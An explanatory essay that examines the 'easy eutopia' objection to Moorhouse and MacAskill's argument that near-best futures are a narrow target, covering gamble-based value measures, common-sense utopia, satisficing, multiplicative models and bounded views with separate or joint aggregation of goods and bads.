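# The easy-eutopia objection to the argument that great futures are a narrow target

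## What does the narrow-target argument claim, and what would make it false?

The narrow-target argument in ethics concludes that most of the value humanity could achieve in the long term lies in a small range of possible futures. A world could therefore be rich, free and peaceful and still fall far short of what was possible. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill set out the argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published in August 2025 by Forethought, the research organisation where they both work. The essay is part of a series that asks whether people who care about the long run should work more on making good futures better, and not only on preventing human extinction.

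Moorhouse and MacAskill use "easy eutopia" for the opposing view, that many likely futures would be near-best even if nobody aimed at what is best. (A eutopia, from the Greek for "good place", is a very good future but not necessarily a perfect one.) The view is clearly appealing, because a future with a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace sounds about as good as anyone could ask for. This is roughly the test case they call common-sense utopia. They admit that their own conclusion is not intuitively obvious. Much of the dispute is about how close, in numbers, such a future comes to the best one.

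### How the argument measures value

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future relative to a moral view. If we rank every way the future could go from worst to best on that view, weighting each by its probability, a best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile. They give it a value of 1, though a future could in principle score higher. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has a value of 0. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

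| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | At the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go | 1 |
| Eutopia, or near-best future | Has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future | 0.9 or more |
| Mostly-great future | Has at least half the value of a best feasible future | 0.5 or more |
| Extinction | No humans and no valuable successor | 0 |

A percentile requires a probability distribution, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use that of a hypothetical observer who knows far more than anyone does today but still cannot predict chaotic processes. If the percentile came from each reader's present beliefs, no reader could discover that she had misjudged how good the best feasible future is. The standard would also rise with any action that improved every possible outcome.

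The numbers between 0 and 1 come from gambles. Let F be some future. Compare a guarantee of F with a gamble that has probability p of a best feasible future and otherwise ends in extinction. When the guarantee and the gamble are exactly as good as each other, the value of F is p:

v(F) = p

Suppose a woman with settled moral views is asking what F is worth, where F is a long, prosperous future in which humanity never leaves the Earth. She compares F for certain with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. The gamble seems better to her than F if the chance of the best feasible future is 90%, and worse if it is 10%. She narrows the range and finds the two equally good at 30%, so for her v(F) = 0.3. In her view F is considerably better than extinction, but it is not mostly-great, and an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than F. If she had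 settled on 95%, F would have been a eutopia.

Equal steps on this scale have equal value. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, even though the second step crosses the 0.5 line.

The measure makes the claim startling. A 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than any future that falls short of mostly-great. So if many futures that seem wonderful do fall short, we should prefer the gamble, with its 40% chance of extinction, to a guarantee of any of them. In its simplest form, the easy-eutopia objection is that anyone who judges a guaranteed future better than the gamble has valued it above 0.54 and so, perhaps without noticing, counted it as mostly-great.

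Moorhouse and MacAskill reply partly by distinguishing hoping from choosing. They use "better" for what one should hope for, and they leave open that choosing the better prospect could be wrong, for instance because no one is permitted to take such large risks on behalf of other people. So refusing to press the button shows little about value. A fairer test is to imagine that chance alone will settle the matter and ask which prospect one would rather hear about. I suspect that many people would still prefer the guarantee, in which case the distinction narrows the objection to one about value but does not answer it. When discussing much longer odds, Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that there is something intuitively wrong with rating small chances of grand futures so highly, whatever one may choose.

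A future that scores low, with only a tiny share of the best feasible value, could still be far better than the world today, and the joy in it would be real. Answering readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in 2026, Moorhouse warned that talk of fractions can make such a future sound barren.

### Which moral views the measure fits

The gamble test works only if a moral view ranks prospects in an orderly way. (A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.) Moorhouse and MacAskill assume four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the theory of rational choice:

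- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two prospects does not change which of them is better.

If all four hold, a single numerical function can represent the ranking, with the value of a gamble equal to the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. We can choose the zero point and unit freely, as with temperature, so Moorhouse and MacAskill can put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. This freedom makes it difficult to compare the stakes of different moral theories.

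Continuity guarantees that the woman in the example has a point of indifference, which is 30%. Someone who thinks that no improvement to an already good future could justify even the smallest chance of extinction violates continuity, so the test can't assign that future a number.

The conditions do not require consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on its outcomes. A person can believe in rights and prohibitions and still rank outcomes as better or worse. The conditions do exclude two kinds of view. On the first, some outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. One might think this of a contemplative civilisation and an exploring one. On the second, there is no impartial goodness, and so nothing to rank. Moorhouse and MacAskill set these views aside without calling them unreasonable. They describe completeness, the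 assumption that all outcomes can be compared, as very substantive, and they cite Erik Carlson's result that some views without it still allow value to be measured on a ratio scale.

The argument depends heavily on how many moral views the method cannot score. A footnote in Forethought's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise* grants that most people today probably have no ranking of outcomes that such a function could represent. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion that most plausible moral views make the target narrow covers only the views that the method can score. If the correct view leaves many futures incomparable, it may be neither true nor false that a given future has less than half the value of the best.

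### A target that nobody aims at

The claim is also conditional. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely mostly-great futures are if humanity survives and nobody makes a more serious effort than people make today to bring about what is best. By this they mean pursuing the best outcomes because they are best, whatever they turn out to be. People in this scenario may still pursue wealth, safety, their families' happiness and many causes.

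How much of the default range counts as mostly-great depends on the moral view. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely under the condition, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give "less than 1%" as an illustration. The more likely such futures are, the more easygoing the view. An extremely easygoing person might think the future is about as good as it can be so long as their friends and family live well and nothing abjectly bad happens elsewhere.

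To overturn the argument, a critic needs a plausible moral view on which a good share of default futures score above 0.5. On such a view, the flaws an abundant world would still have might take away little value, or value might level off early, so that a modest world is already near the top. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some such views exist, so the critic also has to show that this one is at least as plausible as its fussy rivals. Intermediate positions are also possible. If mostly-great futures had a 20% chance by default, the target would be far wider than in the 1% illustration, but hardly anyone would call eutopia easy.

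A target can be narrow and still likely to be hit. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The essay considers two ways future people might successfully aim at the best outcomes.

One possibility is moral convergence, in which most people with power come to the correct view of what is good and are motivated to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them alien and feel no motivation to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different moral views have little reason to reach precisely the same answers through reflection, and approximate agreement is not enough to hit a narrow target.

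They have more hope for trade, where only some people hold the correct view. Suppose that most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians, who count the value of a world as the sum of the wellbeing in it. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each group would have nearly everything it wanted, because the majority's values take few resources to satisfy. The gains from trade shrink if both groups want as many resources as possible for different uses. Threats could also make the outcome worse. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats, the loss would be about two percentage points on a view that weighs good and bad equally, but the future would be worse than extinction if bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods.

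These possibilities changed MacAskill's own estimate of the future's expected value, given survival. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised it to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%. A critic who expects future people to work out what is best and pursue it therefore disputes the estimate, but may agree entirely that the target is narrow.

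### What depends on the answer

The practical stakes come from a simple model in which the expected value of the future is Surviving (S) multiplied by Flourishing (F). S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if that loss does not occur. MacAskill's more technical *Supplement* (2026) counts a future as a near-total loss if its value is within 0.001 of zero. This includes both extinction and a takeover by AI systems that produce nothing of value.

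For illustration, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as feasible, without changing S, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. On these figures, poor flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as non-survival, and raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

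MacAskill does not do the same calculation for someone who thinks eutopia is easy, so the following figures are an addition to his. If S stays at 80% and F is 90%, the expected value is 0.72. Certain survival would add 0.18 and perfect flourishing only 0.08, so survival matters more than twice as much.

In general, perfect flourishing adds S(1 − F) and certain survival adds (1 − S)F, and the two are equal exactly when F equals S. This sets a demanding standard for the objection. At 80% survival, a critic who persuaded everyone that F was 50% would have multiplied MacAskill's figure by five, but poor flourishing would still be four times as large a problem as failing to survive. To reverse the ranking, she would have to persuade them that F was above 80%. The ranking can also reverse when S is very low, and MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*,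 his short summary of the case, that the argument does not hold for readers who think catastrophe very probable.

MacAskill adds a reason to think that the model overstates the value of work on survival. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if an intervention prevents a catastrophe, the chance that the world is badly run rises to 95%, and the expected value of the future it saved falls to 1.9%. The example assumes that a badly run world achieves almost none of its potential value, which a believer in easy eutopia would deny. If even a badly run civilisation tends to end up near the best future, most of this discount disappears.

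All of these calculations compare only the sizes of the two problems, not how easily they could be solved. MacAskill guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but more neglected by a similar factor, and he claims only that the two deserve priority of the same order of magnitude.

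## Does a common-sense utopia already capture most of the value?

The case for an easy eutopia starts from a world almost anyone would welcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can join any of a wide range of groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, and bargaining has replaced war. The Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

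Moorhouse and MacAskill use the name "easygoing liberalism" for a moral view on which this world would be at least mostly-great. Someone who holds it cares mainly that people can live the lives they want, so abundance and freedom are more or less enough. They can hold this view without thinking well of the world today. A person with serious chronic pain who is otherwise content may have a poor quality of life, but an effective cure could make it nearly ideal. Poverty and war might be like that pain for humanity, and wealth and technology might cure them.

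In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, their summary of the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that gives a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and otherwise leads to extinction in a few hundred years. They report that their own intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

Even if the intuition were sound, it would not be enough to support the objection. Preferring the guarantee to this gamble implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1, and a future must be worth at least 0.5 to count as mostly-great. Many people would probably prefer the guarantee at even odds too, but they would be comparing a world they can picture with one they can't. MacAskill himself thinks that people today can hardly begin to picture the best futures within reach.

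### Good enough to accept, or close to the best?

Perhaps the most natural response is that a common-sense utopia is good enough. Philosophers call this satisficing, which means counting an option as acceptable once it is good enough, even if a better one is available. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not frame the dispute this way, but the literature on satisficing helps to separate a claim about choice from a claim about value.

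Satisficing is a rule for choosing between outcomes, so it doesn't change how futures rank in value. Someone can hold that humanity would have no duty to improve on common-sense utopia and also think that it has a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka 2014) distinguishes two versions of the rule. On the absolute version, an outcome is good enough if it is above some fixed level of goodness. On the comparative version, it must come reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could bring about. The comparative version doesn't help the objector, because to apply it she would first have to know how close common-sense utopia comes to the best, which is the question in dispute.

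The absolute version helps her more, but only with some kinds of good. Hurka borrows an example from Michael Slote, the philosopher who did most to defend satisficing. You have had a good lunch and are not hungry, but you would enjoy a free chocolate bar that is within reach. Surely you do nothing wrong by leaving it. Hurka finds the same reasoning unattractive for goods such as knowledge and achievement, because a Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold with little effort and would still have reason to develop his talents further. The claim that common-sense utopia is good enough is therefore more persuasive if we think of it as a happy world than if we think a good life also requires excellence. Even for happiness, Hurka accepts that a happy person can become happier, and denies only that anyone has a duty to make her so.

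The simplest form of the rule has a further problem. Suppose a common-sense utopia were about to develop into something far better, without making anyone worse off. If every result above the threshold is acceptable, a person could block the improvement for no reason and do nothing wrong. Defenders of satisficing can reply that an agent may choose less than the best only when achieving the best would demand too much of them. This is a plausible limit on duty, but it assumes that the far better future is more valuable than the common-sense utopia.

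To answer the narrow-target argument directly, the objector has to claim that above a certain level, further improvements add almost no value. This is an extreme form of bounded view, with a limit so low that a hundred billion happy people nearly reach it. The limit has to apply to the world as a whole, because if it applied only to how much each person's happiness can matter, more happy people would still add value.

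### Flaws that contented people would not notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill first argue that even a common-sense utopia could contain a serious moral flaw. They note that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies that practised some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Often these wrongs were not obvious at the time, even to their victims, and they came more from prevailing moral beliefs than from a shortage of resources. This weakens the comparison with chronic pain, because wealth does not correct mistaken moral beliefs.

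They add that, by the standards of most moral views, the present world also contains catastrophic losses. Cosmopolitans point to children who die of preventable diseases, religious believers to the spread of the wrong faith or of unbelief, and socialists to inequality and alienated work. An easygoing liberal can disregard some of these complaints because she rejects the views behind them, but she has more difficulty with questions that her own view leaves open.

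One such question is how many people there should be, and how well off. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above some positive level adds value, and a life below that level subtracts from it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the same resources could support either 100 billion people at a wellbeing level of 100 or 10 trillion people at a level of 10. On the total view, the smaller population has only a tenth of the value of the larger. If the critical level is 20, the smaller population is very good and the larger is worse than no population at all. Philosophers have also proved, in what are called impossibility theorems, that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of a set of conditions that each seem obvious.

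Length of life raises the same difficulty. A future might contain a few very long-lived beings, or vast numbers of digital beings that each run for one task and then shut down. A critical-level view could give the future of short lives a negative value, however happy each life was. The inhabitants in each of these cases could feel that nothing was wrong. If a larger population would not make existing people better off, they have no personal reason to want one, and the people they fail to create cannot complain.

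Digital beings, meaning minds that run on computers, may also come to far outnumber biological ones. Suppose people own them as they own software today. Common-sense utopia, as described, excludes most of their suffering, but they might still lead much poorer lives than they could have had. Switching one off may amount to killing it, and owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if the being enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Giving digital beings full voting rights is also risky, because a fast-growing digital population could soon control most of how society runs. On views that give human values a special importance, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost. An easygoing liberal who says that people should live as they wish still has to decide who counts as a person, and if most minds in her utopia are property, it may fail by her own standard.

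Wellbeing is a third open question. Hedonists hold that it depends only on conscious experience. Preference-satisfactionists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists include goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Today these accounts give similar practical advice, since money, education and health help people on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to curves that pass through the same few points but differ wildly everywhere else. A civilisation able to design new kinds of minds would face options on which the accounts disagree widely. It might fill the future with "happiness machines", constantly blissful beings with no meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist could see almost nothing of value in that future, while a hedonist could think it a tremendous waste to use the same resources for a future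 of striving, friendship and art.

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not say which answers are right, but they argue that often no choice would guarantee a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. Leaving other star systems untouched would lose most possible value according to anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock, though it can look cautious and some environmentalists would welcome it. If a society gave a third of its resources to each account of wellbeing, it might achieve little more than a third of the possible value on each account, which is too little to be mostly-great.

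This reply works best against people who are unsure of their moral views. For someone whose views are settled, a future loses no value by being flawed only on a rival theory. Disagreement shows that few futures are great on every view, but for each view, many futures could still be great. The flaws must also be very large, individually or combined, to support the narrow-target argument, since a utopia that lost 30% of the best feasible value to inequality would still be mostly-great.

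### The comparison with the hedonic treadmill

Moorhouse and MacAskill use an analogy with the hedonic treadmill to suggest why a mostly-great future seems within reach even if the target is narrow. People often believe that life would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, but once they have it, they find plenty left to want. Similarly, people who had grown used to a common-sense utopia might agree that it was much better than the old world and still see a great deal of room for improvement. If this kept happening, they would eventually admit that the best future had been much further away than they first thought.

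Whether this is evidence about value depends on which judgment we trust. The later, less satisfied judgment might be more accurate because it comes from experience, or it might be distorted, as when someone who has everything she once hoped for stops appreciating it. So the treadmill gives us reason to be less confident in the intuition about common-sense utopia, but little reason to reverse it.

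Moorhouse and MacAskill point out another limit to the comparison. A treadmill makes people discontented, so they notice that something is missing, but many of the flaws Moorhouse and MacAskill describe would cause no discontent. Future people might even engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they would be highly satisfied with circumstances that were mediocre compared with what was possible.

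### Value as a product of many factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model of how one flaw could remove most of a future's value. In this model, the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. In one of their numerical examples, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one factor is 0.03. They see something similar in individual lives, where a person who has everything except freedom from severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to those whose lives go exceptionally well.

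In the general version, the value of the future is

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

where each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The mean of each factor is ½, so the mean of the product is (½)^N. With five factors, the mean is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. Most futures in the model are therefore very poor compared with the best.

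At this point Forethought's text treats the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, although the essay's formal definition uses the 99.99th, which in this model is about 0.64. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not work out what share of futures would be mostly-great, so the calculations from here on are additions to theirs. For five factors, the probability that V exceeds some value v is

P(V > v) = 1 − v × [1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24], where L = −ln v

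A mostly-great future needs at least 0.32, half of 0.64, and the formula gives this a probability of about 0.6%. That is below the 1% that Moorhouse and MacAskill use to illustrate a fussy view, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 99.9th percentile sets the standard, for example, the probability is about 1.6%.

| Assumptions | Mean | 99.99th percentile | Share of mostly-great futures |
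|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Two independent factors from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.25 | 0.99 | 16% |
| Five perfectly correlated factors from 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Five independent factors from 0 to 1, averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |
| Five independent factors from 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 0.59 | 0.92 | 95% |

The assumption that the factors are independent is questionable, because a society wise enough to treat digital beings well is probably more likely to get other moral questions right too. One reply in the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* mentions acting so that all the factors improve together. Even perfect correlation raises the share only to 13%, which makes the target about twenty times as wide but does not make eutopia easy.

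The lowest value each factor can take matters much more. With a floor of 0.8, complete failure on one dimension removes a fifth of the value, and almost every future is mostly-great. An easygoing liberal might believe this about diversity or equality. She has no reason to accept floors of zero unless something else has already persuaded her that a single flaw can ruin a future. The model shows what follows from that belief but doesn't independently support it.

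The multiplicative model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe, because a product of positive numbers is never negative. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, since two disasters would multiply to give a positive value. Adding terrible futures would not make great ones more common, so the omission doesn't help the case for easy eutopia. It matters more for practical advice, because increasing humanity's power could do more harm than good if terrible futures are likely enough.

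### Moorhouse's replies in 2026

A broader version of this complaint came up in April 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good, spent a week on the Forethought essays. In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited readers to put questions to Moorhouse. One reader objected in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that the series assumes a future that is good on balance. Moorhouse agreed that it does not discuss negative futures. He explained that he and MacAskill had wanted to make a more focused argument, and that they did not think negative futures were very unlikely or worth ignoring.

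Moorhouse was also more accommodating towards easygoing views in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* than the essay is. He describes a person who keeps roughly her present values and does not care about scale. She would count the future as great only if her own "neck of the woods" is as she wants it and the rest of the universe avoids what she finds morally repugnant. She expects other values to guide nearly everything else, and she can accept that. Moorhouse calls this position coherent. He thinks it and similar views may be less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

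Even modest standards for the future can be demanding. If someone with such standards would find it repugnant for people to own digital minds, her standards require the whole reachable universe to be free of the practice, and she has little control over most of it. Moorhouse suggests that trade might secure this for her, but her optimism then depends partly on a prediction about how other people will bargain, as well as on her standards.

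Another participant accepted that most plausible moral views are fussy but questioned what follows in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a remote island. The participant preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and asked why we should not focus on improving the ship. We will probably miss the island, according to the series, whereas steady improvement would bring reliable gains along the way.

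This objection is about strategy and doesn't change how narrow the target is. The measure of value doesn't count against steady improvement either, since equal steps count equally anywhere on the scale. Moorhouse was sympathetic to the objection. He treats aiming at great futures as a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and he agreed that the plan most likely to produce a great future could be a bad one, for instance if it meant centralising power and hoping that whoever held it chose well. He hopes that both approaches will recommend similar actions in practice, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The participant was less sure, and pointed to the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* that the nearest improvement sometimes means moving away from the ideal.

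## Can a ceiling on value make the target wide?

Anyone who thinks that a common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future has to reject linear views, on which the most value achievable grows in proportion to the resources used. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, and a utopia around a single star would have far less.

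Size alone may not make the target narrow, because Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that humanity will probably settle other star systems if it survives. The argument therefore depends largely on a second claim, that some uses of resources are far better than others. On a linear view, each region of space and time contributes its value independently, so the best future repeats the most efficient arrangement of matter as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If a few uses of resources are enormously better than the typical one, a universe full of free and happy people could still fall far short of the best.

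The evidence for such a lopsided distribution is only suggestive. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are distributed this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell saying he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, but they doubt he meant it literally. We can't learn much from any of this about minds that nobody has built yet. They add that anyone unsure about the distribution should still expect a lopsided one on average. That raises the expected value of the best uses, but it doesn't show that typical uses probably achieve less than half as much.

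### Why put a ceiling on value?

On a linear view, an extreme gamble can also be better than a guaranteed good future. Suppose one option is a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star, and the other is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. The reachable universe has about 10²² stars, so even a perfect use of one star has only 10⁻²² of the value of the best future. The gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9 of that value, roughly 10¹⁷ times as much as the utopia. Someone with a linear view has to regard the gamble as better, even if she would refuse to take it.

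On a bounded view, no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of positive value. Suppose the ceiling is 1, common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and extinction is worth 0. A gamble between extinction and something better than common-sense utopia then needs more than a 50% chance of success to beat a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A ceiling also makes waste more tolerable, because a civilisation that uses its resources badly can compensate by using more of them. Both features seem to help the case for easy eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views are fussy anyway, for reasons that depend on what the ceiling applies to and the way bad things count against good ones.

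### A ceiling on the whole universe

A ceiling applies most naturally to the value of everything that exists. But the universe may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, so humanity's contribution could be tiny by comparison. Over such a small range, a smooth curve is almost straight, so total value would rise roughly in proportion to what humanity adds.

A simple example, not from the essay, shows the effect. Suppose a universe with x units of good has value x/(x + 1), and humanity could add at most 10 units. If the universe is otherwise empty, using a tenth of humanity's resources produces a value of 0.5 and using all of them produces 0.91, so the smaller future has 55% of the value of the larger one and is mostly-great. If other civilisations already supply 1,000 units, using a tenth of humanity's resources adds only 10.1% as much value as using all of them, almost exactly the 10%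 it would add on a linear view.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results for theories on which the value of a world is not simply a sum over the lives in it. Their results concern a background population, roughly everyone a choice does not affect. As the background grows, average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average wellbeing, comes to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average wellbeing. Critical-level views are linear in the number of people at any given level of wellbeing, so the size of the future matters again.

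Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. This background population is large compared with the number of lives that most everyday choices affect, but it is negligible beside the 10⁵² lives that the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates an interstellar civilisation might support. Only other civilisations could provide a background larger than that. The whole universe is at least 100 times larger than the part we can reach, so if life is common, at least 99% of it is out of reach. But Tarsney and Thomas call the hypothesis that life is common entirely speculative. If we are alone, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe could still make the target wide.

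The shape of the curve matters too. Take f(x) = 1 − 2^(−x), on which each extra unit of good closes half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. If the rest of the universe already contains W units, adding h more raises the total value by

f(W + h) − f(W) = 2^(−W) × f(h)

The background shrinks every gain by the same factor, so adding any number of happy aliens doesn't bring this curve closer to a straight line. Moorhouse and MacAskill's general claim therefore has exceptions. This one is unattractive, however, because each extra unit of bad counts twice as much as the one before. If humanity's future contained ten units more bad than good, the loss would be 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 times the most that humanity could ever add. Extinction would be better than a 99.9% chance of the best feasible future and a 0.1% chance of that loss.

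### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

The other option is a difference-making view, which puts the ceiling on the value humanity adds, regardless of how much good exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, where only what happens inside our bubble matters, however many others there are. The ceiling must also be low enough for humanity to get near it, or the view will again be linear in practice.

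Difference-making views have a general problem. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher probability of reaching some level. It is hard to see how the dominated prospect could be better. But Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that someone who is risk-averse about the difference she makes will sometimes prefer the dominated prospect. In their example, a fair coin decides how good the world will be. The figures here use 1 for a small bonus that is a variable in the paper.

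| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the world would be at 0 or 10 without the agent's action. Prospect A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 10 or 20. Prospect B adds 21 if the world would be at 0 and nothing if it would be at 10, so the world ends up at 21 or 10. B stochastically dominates A, because both give an even chance of 10 but B's other outcome is 21 rather than 20. If the agent values the difference she makes by its square root, however, A is worth 3.16 to her and B only 2.29 on average, so she picks the worse prospect. Any bounded curve that flattens as the difference grows creates the same conflict in some cases. The example is about one person, but it also applies to humanity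 if the coin stands for how well things are going in the rest of the universe.

Two such agents can also defeat each other's aims. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, each of two people can either save two lives for certain but cause a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. Each person prefers the safe option, so together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives and caused no harm.

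Greaves and colleagues conclude only that these preferences cannot come from pure benevolence, and leave open that other moral considerations might support them. This does little to help the objector, because the narrow-target argument is about which prospects are better, and that is what benevolence tracks. A ceiling on the value of everything we can causally affect has a similar problem. Tarsney and Thomas describe two agents who have the same theory and perfect information but act at different times, and so count different people. As a result, they end up with an outcome that both rank below one they could have had.

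### Counting goods and bads separately or together

Suppose the objector accepts these costs. Whether her view is easygoing then depends on how it combines good and bad things. Separate aggregation applies the bounded function to goods and to bads separately, then adds the results. Joint aggregation subtracts bads from goods first, then applies the function to the net amount. With g units of good and b of bad, and with goods and bads treated symmetrically, the two values are

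- separate: f(g) − f(b)
- joint: f(g − b)

This example is also an addition to the essay. Let f(x) = 1 − 2^(−x) for positive amounts, with a mirror image for negative ones, and let one unit be a star system's worth. One flawless star system is then worth 0.5, so a common-sense utopia just counts as mostly-great. Suppose a civilisation has 10²² units of good and b units of bad. The value of the good is almost exactly 1, the ceiling, so on the separate view the civilisation's total value is about 2^(−b).

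| Bads, in star systems' worth | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 |

On the separate view, bads amounting to one part in 10²² are enough to bring the future down to the edge of mostly-great. The same share of today's global wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate views are fussy because a mostly-great future must be almost free of bads. If the worst bads weigh more than the best goods, or if the disvalue of bads has no limit, the future must contain an even smaller share of them.

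The separate view is much less demanding of small civilisations, because it penalises the absolute amount of bad rather than its proportion. A society of about ten star systems that used 5% of its resources for bad ends would still score about 0.7. So the separate view is fussy mainly if humanity spreads widely, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect.

A defender of separate aggregation could also question the standard of comparison. Perhaps no large civilisation can eliminate bads entirely, in which case the best feasible future contains some too. Suppose it contains b* units. Dividing by its value gives

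2^(−b) / 2^(−b*) = 2^(b* − b)

Any future with no more than b* + 1 units of bad is then mostly-great. If b* is 10, a future with 11 units scores 0.5, although in the table it would have scored almost nothing. The width of the target therefore depends on how much the amount of bad varies between futures. It is wide if all large civilisations end up within one star system's worth of each other, and narrow if the amounts range over many orders of magnitude.

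A gentler curve, such as f(x) = x/(x + 1), widens the range. Any future with up to 2b* + 1 units of bad is then mostly-great, which is about twice as much bad as the best feasible future contains. The reply therefore shows that a mostly-great future can contain some bad. But the treatment of digital minds alone could plausibly change the amount of suffering by far more than a factor of two, so the target probably remains narrow.

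### What the joint view costs

Joint aggregation does make the target wide. In the example, a civilisation that spent 60% of its resources on goods and 40% on equally weighty bads would still be near the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that such a view is probably easygoing, so their case against it depends on the view being implausible.

Their main complaint is what they call scale-tipping. Imagine millions of galaxies of good things exactly balanced by a million galaxies of bad ones, so that the future is only as good as extinction. Then add one common-sense utopia around one star. The net amount rises from 0 to 1, the value rises from 0 to 0.5, and the future becomes mostly-great. It seems absurd that such a small addition could make so much difference. Such perfect balance would be very rare, but the case illustrates a much more general feature of the joint view, which is that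 a million galaxies of suffering count for almost nothing once goods are comfortably ahead.

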